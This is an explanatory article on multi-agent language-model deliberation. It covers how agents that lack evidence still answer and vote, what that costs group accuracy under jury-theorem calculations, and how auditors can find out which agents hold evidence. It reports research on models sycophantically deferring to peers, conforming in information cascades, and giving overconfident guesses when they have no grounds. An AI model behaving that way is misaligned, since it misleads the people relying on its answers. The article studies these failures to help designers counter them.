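# Uninformed agents in multi-agent language model deliberation

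## What an uninformed agent is and how language models deliberate

Multi-agent deliberation is a way of getting one answer from several language models, the text-generating programs behind systems such as ChatGPT. Each agent is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions, context (the text it can see) and turn to speak. The agents answer a question, read each other's statements for one or more rounds, and may revise what they said. A rule then turns their answers into a single group answer.

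The agents can hold different information, and designers often want them to. In forecasting experiments, *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) found little measurable benefit from discussion when every agent had identical evidence, which is a reason to divide documents among the agents. But dividing them can leave some agents with nothing relevant. Those agents still answer and vote, and the other agents read what they write.

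For example, five agents, A to E, have to say whether a customer may end a supply contract during its first year. The right answer is yes. A, B and C each have the pages with the termination clause, and each reads it correctly 80% of the time. D and E have only the question.

### From prompt to group answer

A deliberation starts when each agent receives a prompt containing the question, any documents meant for that agent, and instructions on the form of the reply. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) used a typical prompt in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, instructing each agent to summarize its reasoning briefly and then answer in a fixed format. In this first round, no agent sees another's response, so the contract group produces five separate answers.

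Next comes the exchange. The software copies the responses of the other four agents into each agent's context and adds a second prompt, which in the version of Wynn and colleagues includes the words "can you give an updated answer?" Each agent then writes a new response, and the cycle repeats for as many rounds as the designer has set (two, in their experiments). If the responses are too long for the context, another call to the model summarises them first. With one added term, their notation for a single revision is

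$$g_i^t \sim l_i\big(P(q,\ e_i,\ o_i^t,\ g_i^{t-1})\big)$$

where $g_i^t$ is the response of agent $i$ in round $t$, $l_i$ is its model, $P$ is the prompt, $q$ is the question, $o_i^t$ is what the other agents said in the previous round and $g_i^{t-1}$ is what the agent itself said then. The added term is $e_i$, the agent's own documents. Wynn and colleagues had no need of it, because their agents answered quiz questions from what the models had learned in training.

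For D and E, $e_i$ is empty. D has also heard nothing from the other agents in the opening round, so its first answer depends only on the wording of the question and the model's tendencies. Anything D later learns about the contract comes through $o_i^t$, from what A, B and C happen to report. If A quotes the clause and D then switches to yes, D's vote adds no evidence beyond what A already provided. D still counts as uninformed after the switch, because the term refers to the evidence an agent brings to the discussion.

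In the last step, the agents settle on a group answer, usually by vote or by consensus. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compares seven decision rules. In simple voting, each agent casts one vote and the most popular answer wins; the other voting rules let agents rank the answers, approve as many as they like, or divide 25 points among them. Under the consensus rules, the agents work on one shared answer until more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them agree. Groups built on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, needed 1.42 rounds on average to reach consensus. Approval voting produced no decision in 59% of cases, often because the agents approved every answer.

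Some designers have another model make the decision instead. The debate set-up in *UMAS* (2026) ends by showing a model all the agents' solutions and asking it for a final answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) combines the two methods by taking a majority vote first and having a supervising model break ties.

### Two things called debate

Much of this procedure goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). They hoped that a "society of minds" comparing answers would catch errors that one model misses. Three agents running a ChatGPT model for two rounds reached 82% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 67% for a single agent and 69% for a majority vote without discussion. On grade-school mathematics, discussion reached 85%, a single agent 77% and a majority vote 81%, but the gap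 between discussion and the vote was within the error margins. Sometimes the group reached the right answer even though every agent had started with a wrong one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

Du and colleagues also noticed that their agents were rather "agreeable", and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. In the main experiments, though, they gave the same question to copies of the same model. No agent lacked a document that another had, so the gains provide little evidence about a group like the contract group. Researchers later found that discussion can also lower accuracy.

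The word "debate" has an older use in AI safety. Wynn and colleagues trace it to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot easily check. In this adversarial form of debate, two models argue opposite sides and a human or model judge decides between them. In the contract case, A would argue that the customer may leave, B would argue that the customer may not, and the judge would not have seen the contract.

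Du and colleagues' method is cooperative deliberation, despite its name. No agent has a side to defend, any agent may change its answer, and the agents who speak also decide the outcome. Adversarial debate deliberately makes the judge the uninformed party and gives the debaters no vote. In a cooperative group, any of the speakers may be uninformed, and nothing in the procedure identifies which ones. D and E, for example, argue as if they had first-hand knowledge and then vote on the answer.

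### Who counts as uninformed

An uninformed agent has no documents, observations or reliable knowledge of its own that bear on the question. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, calling an agent uninformed if it receives the task without any extra passage. The paper's tasks test common sense, general knowledge and moral judgment, so such an agent may already know the answer. In our example, the contract is private, so the model behind D has no knowledge of this clause, however capable it is.

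An informed agent's mistake can be traced to a passage. One time in five, A misreads the termination clause and says no, but B can reread the clause and point to the word A missed. If D says no, there is no passage to reread. A may also hold a document that is wrong, such as a superseded draft of the contract. Becker and colleagues call such agents misinformed, and they found that a relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points in tests of Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. A false document does harm because it bears on the question, whereas D has no document.

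D is also not deceptive, because it isn't trying to lead the group to a wrong answer. It follows its instructions and will sometimes be right by luck, so a search for bad intent would find nothing.

The distinction designers need most often is perhaps between an uninformed agent and a weak model. Wynn and colleagues grouped GPT-4o-mini, which scored 83% on a broad knowledge test by itself, with Mistral-7B, which scored 34%. Mistral-7B is weak from one question to the next, whereas an agent is uninformed only about a particular question. Even the best available model is uninformed about a contract it has not seen, and Mistral-7B is informed if it has the right pages, though not very reliable. A stronger model would help with weakness, but D and E need the pages or a way to abstain from the vote.

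### Why an agent with no evidence answers anyway

The procedure and the prompts partly explain why uninformed agents give answers. In the experiments of Kaesberg and colleagues, each agent has a turn in every round, and all agents must vote under the voting rules. The opening debate prompt in *UMAS* consists of the question and the line "Make sure to state your answer at the end of the response." An agent that follows this instruction will state an answer whether or not it has grounds for one.

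Training adds to the pressure to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or an "I don't know". Developers select models by these scores. Suppose D has an even chance of guessing right. Guessing scores half a point on average and abstaining scores zero, so D should guess. If the test deducted three points for a mistake, guessing would score 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on average, and D should abstain. With a penalty of $L$ for a mistake, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

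Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt may not be enough to make a model abstain when it should. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested this with 11 leading models of the time on mathematics, medical and science questions. As the penalty rose, the models' expected score soon fell below what they would have earned by never answering. *AbstentionBench* (2025) likewise found that models struggled to abstain on most of its sets of unanswerable questions.

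Prompt wording seems to affect abstention more than the scoring rule does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that, in open models, a prompt format that allowed abstention raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the confidence the scoring rule required from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A designer can therefore probably get D to abstain by offering the option, but the same line in the prompt may also lead A, who has the pages, to abstain.

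Current models differ widely in this respect. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a test of factual recall, includes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. The rate is 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% in September, down from 92%, on an earlier set of questions. These tests cover single models without peers or documents, so they do not show what the same models do when four other agents are waiting for a vote, but they suggest that whether D speaks up depends a good deal on which model D runs on.

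### How an empty contribution changes the result

The simplest way uninformed agents can change the group's answer is through the vote count. Suppose A and B read the clause correctly and answer yes, while C misreads it and answers no. The agents with pages favor yes by two to one. If D and E, who have no pages, both guess no, the group answers no by three to two, although no agent persuaded another. Two guesses won't always match, but copies of one model tend to behave alike. In one experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a branch of their code the same name.

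Extra votes can also help. In the groups Becker and colleagues studied, agents without a passage often outvoted the one agent with a false passage, which made discussion look more robust than it was. Unlike D and E here, those agents could draw on general knowledge.

Agents can also mistake an empty contribution for evidence. A reads "no" from D without knowing that D has no pages, and takes the answer as a sign that D has seen something. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in a simpler setting, where one agent hands a draft to a second agent that has its own evidence. Of the questions that the second agent answered correctly without the draft, it got 11% wrong with the draft across five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and 32% wrong in the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of 82 cases that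 they examined closely, the second agent had adopted the specific wrong answer in the draft.

Gong and colleagues also tried changing only the stated conclusion of a message, keeping the rest of its reasoning the same. This significantly changed the second agent's answers in four of nine tests. D is in a fairly similar position, since it has a conclusion to offer and little else. But these tests involved a hand-off between two agents, and a group of five may behave differently.

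Three terms describe what can follow from such signals:

- **Conformity** is changing an answer towards what peers say because they say it, as when C reads the clause correctly, sees "no" from D and E, and switches to no although neither has cited a page.
- **Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with a stated view at the expense of accuracy, as when B, replying to a confident message from E, endorses E's reading while the clause in B's own context contradicts it.
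- An **information cascade** is a sequence in which later speakers follow earlier ones whatever their own evidence says, as when D opens with a guess of no, E repeats it, and A, B and C fall in line one after another with the right pages in front of them.

The term "sycophancy" first described how models treat their users, and Wynn and colleagues are among those who extend it to how models treat each other. Sycophancy is one possible cause of conformity, but an agent might also conform because it reasonably infers that four other agents are unlikely to be wrong.

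The remaining route is attention. Everything an agent writes is added to the text the others work from, and that text is limited. In Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments, agents could see messages from at most the two previous turns. Under that limit, if A quotes a clause in the first turn, the others can no longer see it by the fourth unless somebody repeats it, and replies to D and E leave fewer turns for doing so.

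Evidence does get lost in discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, broke ethical dilemmas and news issues into short factual statements, divided these among agents, and checked after each round which ones still appeared in any agent's response. After three rounds, groups running GPT-4.1 had lost up to 72% of the facts that mattered for the judgment, while groups running Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 had lost roughly 22% to 38%. But every agent in that study held some of the facts, so uninformed agents did not cause these losses. Becker and colleagues gave single agents irrelevant or meaningless passages and found that these usually lowered accuracy by no more than 6 percentage points. Empty statements seem likely to crowd out some evidence in a long discussion, but the support for this route is much weaker than for the other two.

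## Finding out which agents hold evidence

In the contract group it is clear from the start which agents have the pages, but an auditor of a working group often has to find this out. Agents may search for their own documents and find nothing useful, software may cut off part of a long file before it reaches the model, and a model may have learned the answer in training. D and E also write in much the same style as A, B and C, so it is hard to tell from the transcript which agents hold evidence.

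### A procedure for sorting the agents

The checks should come before the agents read each other's statements, because after the first exchange A's evidence is in everyone's context.

1. Record the exact text that each agent receives, including search results, and mark the passages that bear on the question.
2. Ask each agent for a private answer, telling it that no other agent will see the reply.
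3. Offer "I don't have enough information" as a third option beside yes and no.
4. Put the same question to a fresh copy of the agent with the documents removed and everything else unchanged.
5. Compare the answers with and without documents over repeated runs, and preferably over several questions of the same kind.

The record is the most direct check, but it only shows what an agent could have used. A may have received forty pages and answered without using the relevant one. The record also omits whatever the model learned in training. If the question were about a well-known statute instead of a private contract, D could be well informed without any documents.

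A private answer is free of peer influence, but its correctness says little about whether the agent had evidence. Suppose an auditor knows that three of the five agents are informed, but not which three. Informed agents are right 80% of the time and guessers 50%. After one correct answer, the probability that the agent who gave it is informed is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.71$$

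compared with 0.6 before. A wrong answer lowers it to about 0.38. The auditor also needs to know the right answer to do this sum, which is rarely possible outside a test.

The option to abstain can work well. In one experiment, agents mostly answered "unknown" before hearing others' testimony. But some models still guess, and the option may also lead A to abstain.

Testing agents without the documents can show whether they already know the answer from training. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, used a version of this check on questions for search agents, which look up documents before they answer. They dropped questions that agents could answer within three attempts without searching, since the models had probably seen the answers in training. The same rule would fail on yes-or-no questions, because an agent guessing at random has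 a seven in eight chance of being right at least once in three attempts.

The comparison in the last step doesn't require the auditor to know the right answer:

| With documents | Without documents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answer | Abstains, or the answer varies | The agent is using its documents |
| Steady answer | The opposite answer, steadily | The documents override the model's default |
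| Steady answer | The same answer | The model already knows, or has a fixed bias |
| Abstains, or varies | Abstains, or varies | The agent is uninformed, or can't use what it has |

An agent may give the same answer every time and still have misread the page. An auditor can separate knowledge from bias in the third row by swapping in a clause with the opposite meaning. An agent that reads the page should then change its answer.

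Finding out which agents hold evidence takes more than a few trials. On contract questions, A would score 80% with the pages and about 50% without them. With 20 questions in each condition, this 30-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

The comparison can also fail when an agent holds only part of the evidence needed to answer the question. Its document may be essential to the group without changing the agent's private answer.

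### Hidden profile tasks

Psychologists study such cases in human groups with the hidden profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Each member holds part of the evidence, and the group can find the right answer only by pooling it. The facts everyone has point to a wrong option. Members don't know which of their facts the others lack, and a group that mostly discusses the shared facts will tend to agree on that option.

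Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the design for language models as HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate a village. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

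- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together, the private facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. An agent with only one of these facts has little reason to choose the driveway.

Each agent $i$ starts with $I_i = I_s \cup I_i^u$, where $I_s$ is the set of shared facts and $I_i^u$ is the set of facts that only this agent holds. The agents vote privately, talk for several rounds and vote again. Li and colleagues compare the share of correct votes after discussion with the accuracy of single agents given every fact at the start, a condition they call the full profile. If agents do well with the full profile and badly after discussion, they are failing to pool the facts rather than failing to reason from them.

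Three of the tasks are Li and colleagues' own, five come from studies of human groups, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other 57. Li and colleagues generated 200 candidates and kept those on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. These tasks were therefore selected for low accuracy when agents have only their own facts, and they are not a sample of ordinary questions. The filter did not limit accuracy after discussion.

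### What HiddenBench found

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta in groups of three or four, with ten sessions per task. On average, 30.1% of votes were correct after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower after discussion than with all the facts. Better individual reasoning didn't reliably produce better groups among these models, all of which are older than today's leading ones.

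People have similar trouble. On three of the tasks, 24 groups of four people went from 12.5% correct before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 went from 0.8% before discussion to 23.3% after it, compared with 73.3% when it had every fact.

The private votes are perhaps the most important result for someone trying to identify which agents hold evidence. Before discussion, agents chose the right option between 8% and 22% of the time, depending on the model, whereas a random choice among the three options would be right a third of the time. Yet every agent held a fact that the group needed. An auditor who counted agents as informed only if they voted correctly would have classed most of them as uninformed.

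Removing an agent's private fact would often have left its vote unchanged, because the shared facts already favored the wrong option. But the instructions for generating tasks required every private fact to be necessary, so leaving out any agent that held one would make the question unanswerable. A better check in such cases is to give one agent all the documents, remove one member's share at a time, and see which removals change the answer.

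Further experiments traced the failure to agents not sharing all their facts. On 18 tasks, ordinary discussion gave 3.7% accuracy with GPT-4.1 and 17.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the software attached all of an agent's facts to its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6% and 98.2%. Adding a "secretary" agent that summarized the discussion each round raised accuracy only to 24.1% and 71.3%, because it could only repeat what someone had already said.

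Asking agents to disclose their information helped less than enforcing disclosure. In tests of GPT-4.1 on three tasks, prompting agents to share all information raised accuracy from 23.3% to 46.7%, and telling them that their information differed raised it to 36.7%. Longer discussions didn't reliably improve accuracy, which was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty, with wide error margins.

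Making one agent in four argue against the others raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% with GPT-4.1 but lowered it from 88.9% to 30.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger groups seemed to gain less from discussion, which added 35 points with three agents and less than one point with seven. However, Li and colleagues had only five to seven tasks for most group sizes, and groups of six gained more than groups of five.

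A short protocol did better than any of the prompts. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy on the 18 tasks was 80.0% with GPT-4.1, 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had scored 4.3% in ordinary discussion.

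Attaching documents automatically would also help to show which agents in the contract group hold evidence. The first messages from A, B and C would arrive with the termination clause attached, and those from D and E with nothing attached, whatever the agents wrote. If the agents have to list their own evidence instead, the result depends on whether D admits to having none. HiddenBench doesn't show whether an agent would admit this, because all of its agents had some evidence.

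### Whether models know when they lack grounds

One source of evidence is AA-Omniscience, which lets models decline to answer. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Version 1.1, released in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrects ambiguous ones and adds new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

In full, the formula that Artificial Analysis gives for this version's hallucination rate is

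$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are false.

Much lower rates are possible, since the two Gemini 4 models are at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, 8%, so a low rate doesn't require broad knowledge. A model can also have broad knowledge and a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, as its scale implies, Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of all questions wrong, which is more than half of the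 21% it doesn't answer correctly.

A model can therefore lead the test while guessing often. Gemini 4 Carbon led it in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but it also has one of the lowest hallucination rates at medium effort. A designer choosing a model for a group with uneven evidence should check the hallucination rate separately from the overall score.

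The formula also leaves out lucky guesses. These are probably rare on open factual questions but common on yes-or-no ones. If D guessed on half of a set of contract questions and abstained on the rest, about a quarter of its responses would be wrong. The formula would give a guessing rate of 0.25/0.75, or 33%, instead of 50%.

If these rates carry over to missing documents and informed agents always answer, an answer from an agent running GPT-6.2 Astra would raise the probability that the agent is informed from 60% to 72%. An answer from an agent running Gemini 4 Argon, which has a 4% rate, would raise it to 97%. The first assumption is a large one, since recalling a fact and noticing that a document is missing may be quite different abilities.

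SeekBench, Shao and colleagues' benchmark for search agents, measures something closer to the second ability. At each turn, an annotator judges whether the retrieved evidence is clear ($C = 1$) and whether it is sufficient ($Q = 1$). The evidence state is the sum $E = C + Q$, where 0 is poor, 1 is partial and 2 is good. An agent in state 0 may still have retrieved evidence, but that evidence is both unclear and insufficient, so the agent is similar but not identical to D.

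Human experts annotated 190 records of agents at work, and GPT-4.1-mini then labeled 28,493 more. The agents were Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model with worked examples in its prompt, and four agents trained to search by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. Shao and colleagues call an answer overconfident if the agent gave it without ever reaching good evidence. This happened in 63.1% of cases with the plain model, 51.1% with worked examples and 35.3% with the trained agents.

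The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered with poor evidence. But the decision to answer was only weakly related to the quality of the evidence, and the plain model answered at about the same pace whether or not it had found good evidence.

More caution also had a drawback. Search-R1, one of the trained agents, had the lowest rate of overconfident answers, 22.6%, but in 18.7% of cases it found good evidence and still gave no final answer. In a contract group, an agent like Search-R1 would make a better D but a worse A. These were 7-billion-parameter models, far smaller than current leading systems, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold for newer agents.

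### Usable and weak signals

The strongest sign that an agent holds evidence is a change in its answer when someone removes or alters its documents, together with a record of what those documents were. The main exception is the hidden profile case, where agents must combine their separate evidence to find the right answer, so the test has to cover the pooled evidence.

Specific claims that match an agent's own documents are also a usable sign that it holds evidence. Shao and colleagues measured the share of reasoning steps in which the retrieved text supported every factual claim. The share was between 7% and 9% for most agents with poor evidence, and it reached 64% for the plain model with good evidence. For Search-R1 it was only 14% even with good evidence, so an agent that cites nothing may still have the relevant documents. One agent retrieved a passage naming the winner of a television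 contest, but ignored it and kept searching before eventually giving the right name.

An auditor can partly automate this check. In *Beyond Final Outcomes*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each agent's statement into single claims and score from 0 to 1 how well a source text supported each one. They counted a claim as supported if it scored 0.75 or above. An unsupported claim could be a sound inference, background knowledge or an invention. They tested the method on discussions of news stories. They checked their measure of agreement between agents against human ratings, but did not check the support scores this way.

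For the contract group, the auditor would compare each agent's first statement with that agent's recorded text. An invented quotation from D would fail this check, because D's record contains no contract. Later statements are less useful, since D can match the contract exactly by repeating A's quotation.

Abstention is a moderately good sign that an agent lacks evidence, at least for models that answer readily when they have it. Answering is a weaker sign that an agent has evidence. If the model often guesses, an answer is little indication of evidence, and a correct answer is only slightly better. Stated confidence is a poor substitute for evidence because it can rise during discussion even when the answer is wrong. This is also a problem for rules that use confidence to decide who may speak.

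The full procedure requires 200 model calls before discussion begins if five agents each answer 20 questions with and without documents. A designer could therefore run it only when setting up the group and after changing the model or the prompts, and in daily use rely on the record of documents.

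## Calculating what an uninformed vote costs

Uninformed agents can lower a group's accuracy by voting and by influencing the other agents. To isolate the effect of voting, suppose that the agents in the contract group answer without seeing each other's answers, and the majority answer wins. D and E can then lower the group's accuracy only through their two votes.

### The jury theorem

The usual starting point is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, state it for an odd number of voters $N$, each of whom is right with probability $p$. A majority is $m = (N+1)/2$ votes, so the group is right with probability

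$$P_N = \sum_{h=m}^{N} \binom{N}{h} p^h (1-p)^{N-h}$$

Each term is the chance of exactly $h$ right votes. As the group grows, $P_N$ rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below one half. With $p = 0.8$, $P_N$ passes 99% at 13 voters. If $p$ is exactly one half, $P_N$ stays at one half, so the majority of 1,001 voters guessing at random is no more likely to be right than a single voter.

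The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- voters choose independently of one another;
- all voters are equally accurate;
- a simple majority decides;
- there are two options, one of which is right;
- both options are equally likely to be right before anyone votes.

For A, B and C alone, the formula gives $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 + 0.8^3 = 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896$. Voting raises their accuracy from 80% each to 89.6% as a group.

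### Adding two empty votes

When D and E vote too, the agents are no longer equally accurate, but we can still easily work out the result from the number of informed agents who are right. Each cell in the last four columns below shows the chance that the group is right given that number.

| Informed agents right | Probability | D and E abstain | Two independent coin-flips | One shared coin-flip | Shared wrong guess |
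|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Group accuracy** | | **89.6%** | **82.4%** | **75.2%** | **51.2%** |

If two informed agents are right, the group needs one more right vote, and there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two independent coin flips is right. If only one informed agent is right, both coin flips have to be right, which has a 25% chance. The group's total probability of being right is $0.512 + 0.384 \times 0.75 + 0.096 \times 0.25 = 0.824$.

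If D and E vote by the same coin flip, they decide the result whenever the informed agents disagree. The group is then right with probability $0.512 + (0.384 + 0.096) \times 0.5 = 0.752$. If D and E share a wrong guess, the group is right only when A, B and C all are, which has probability $0.8^3 = 51.2\%$. Grofman and colleagues use the same five accuracies (three of 0.8 and two of 0) to show that a group can be right more than half the time even though its average member is right only 48% of the time.

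When the guess D and E share is right, the group's accuracy is 99.2%, because it needs only one more right vote from A, B or C. An auditor who tested the group on such questions would conclude that D and E were helping.

With more uninformed agents, the informed ones can lose all influence over the result. Four agents who share a wrong guess always outvote A, B and C, even when all three have read the clause correctly. If the four share a single coin flip, the group's accuracy falls to 50%, whatever A, B and C have read. If each of the four flips its own coin, accuracy falls much less, to about 77%.

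### Weighting votes by accuracy

Much of this loss comes from giving every agent an equal vote. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing Group Judgmental Accuracy*, looked for the best rule when members differ in ability. If votes are independent and both options are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives agent $i$ the weight

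$$w_i \propto \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the agent is right. This follows from Bayes' theorem. A yes from A multiplies the odds in favor of yes by 0.8/0.2 = 4, whereas a yes from D multiplies them by 0.5/0.5 = 1 and leaves them unchanged. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so A's vote has a weight of log 4, or about 1.39, and D's has a weight of zero.

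Grofman and colleagues give an example with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. An equal vote is right just under 88% of the time, which is worse than following one of the better members. A weighted vote is right 93% of the time, because the weaker members then decide only when the two better ones disagree.

The weights also show how accurate extra agents must be to improve an equal vote. D and E can change the result only when A, B and C split two to one, which puts the majority ahead by one informed vote, or log 4. If D and E are independent and each is right two thirds of the time, each has a weight of log 2, and their combined weight exactly equals that lead. Adding them therefore helps only if each is right more than two thirds of the time. If each were right 60% of the time, they would have some information but would still lower the group's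 accuracy, to 86.9%. If they always gave the same answer, they would have to be right more than 80% of the time to help.

Designers rarely know these accuracies. Grofman and colleagues describe a way to estimate them without an answer key, by scoring how often each member agrees with the majority. In the contract group, A would agree with the majority 80% of the time and D 62% of the time if D and E flipped separate coins. If D and E shared one coin flip, A would agree 76% of the time and D 74%. D would then score almost as well as an agent with the pages, because two matching guesses help to form the majority.

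### Why copies of one model share guesses

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software draws the reply from those probabilities. D and E run the same model on nearly the same prompt, so their probabilities are nearly the same. If the model gives "no" a 95% chance on this question and each agent's answer is drawn separately, both answer no about 90% of the time.

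Across many questions, that tendency may be right half the time, so each agent alone would be as accurate as a coin flip. The group's accuracy would be 76.6%, much closer to the result for one shared coin flip than to the result for two independent ones. A designer can estimate this loss by giving D and E a set of test questions without documents and recording the share $a$ on which they give the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. If each agent is right half the time, the group's accuracy is $0.896 - 0.144a$.

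Even a weak shared tendency can decide the result in a large group. Grofman and colleagues report a theorem about voters who follow an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise choose independently. Suppose that probability is 20%, and the leader and the independent voters are each right 60% of the time. About 68% of votes are right when the leader is right, but only about 48% when the leader is wrong. The group is therefore right only as often as its leader, however large it grows. A model's default answer could have the same effect even if no agent reads another's vote.

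Giving the copies different roles may not make them independent. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, set up three GPT-5.5 Chat agents as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and had them judge whether a text supported a claim. Across six datasets, the correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93, where 1 would mean they were wrong on exactly the same items. The skeptic was more independent on some datasets. The correlation between its errors and the advocate's was 0.29 on one dataset but 0.98 on another. Rewriting the role prompts didn't remove most of the errors. Of 120 test items, the group got 49 wrong with the original prompts and with all seven alternatives. All three agents had the evidence and read each other's arguments, which may have raised the correlations.

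The same problem can affect A, B and C. If all three run the same model and always misread the same clauses, their majority vote is right 80% of the time instead of 89.6%. Adding D and E would then not lower accuracy, because three identical votes always beat two, but the second and third informed agents would not raise it either.

### How much different models' errors overlap

Using different models seems an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of effective votes among $k$ judges is

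$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, which gives $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ effective votes. With the same correlation, no number of judges would amount to more than about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine members agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent judges. Some items were ambiguous even to people, but the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

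The stable weighting methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with weights set using the right answers. The log-odds rule corrects for differences in accuracy, but it treats each vote as independent evidence, so it counts a shared mistake several times.

Models from different companies can also make surprisingly similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known link gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so replacing every agent with a better model may make the group less diverse.

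Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help to explain why mixing models has a limited effect. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Diversity reduces only the second term. In one test, the judgments of 15 open-weight models were read from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the activity was read another way. For D and E, who are each wrong half the time, the same drop in correlation would raise the contract group's accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, while removing their votes would raise it by at least 7.2 points.

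Designers can check for shared errors by measuring how often agents disagree. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) suggest comparing the splits in a real panel with those expected from independent voters. If A, B and C are independent and each right 80% of the time, they should disagree on 48% of questions. If they disagree on only 10%, they probably share errors, unless most questions are very easy or the agents are more accurate than the designer thinks.

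### The swing voter's curse

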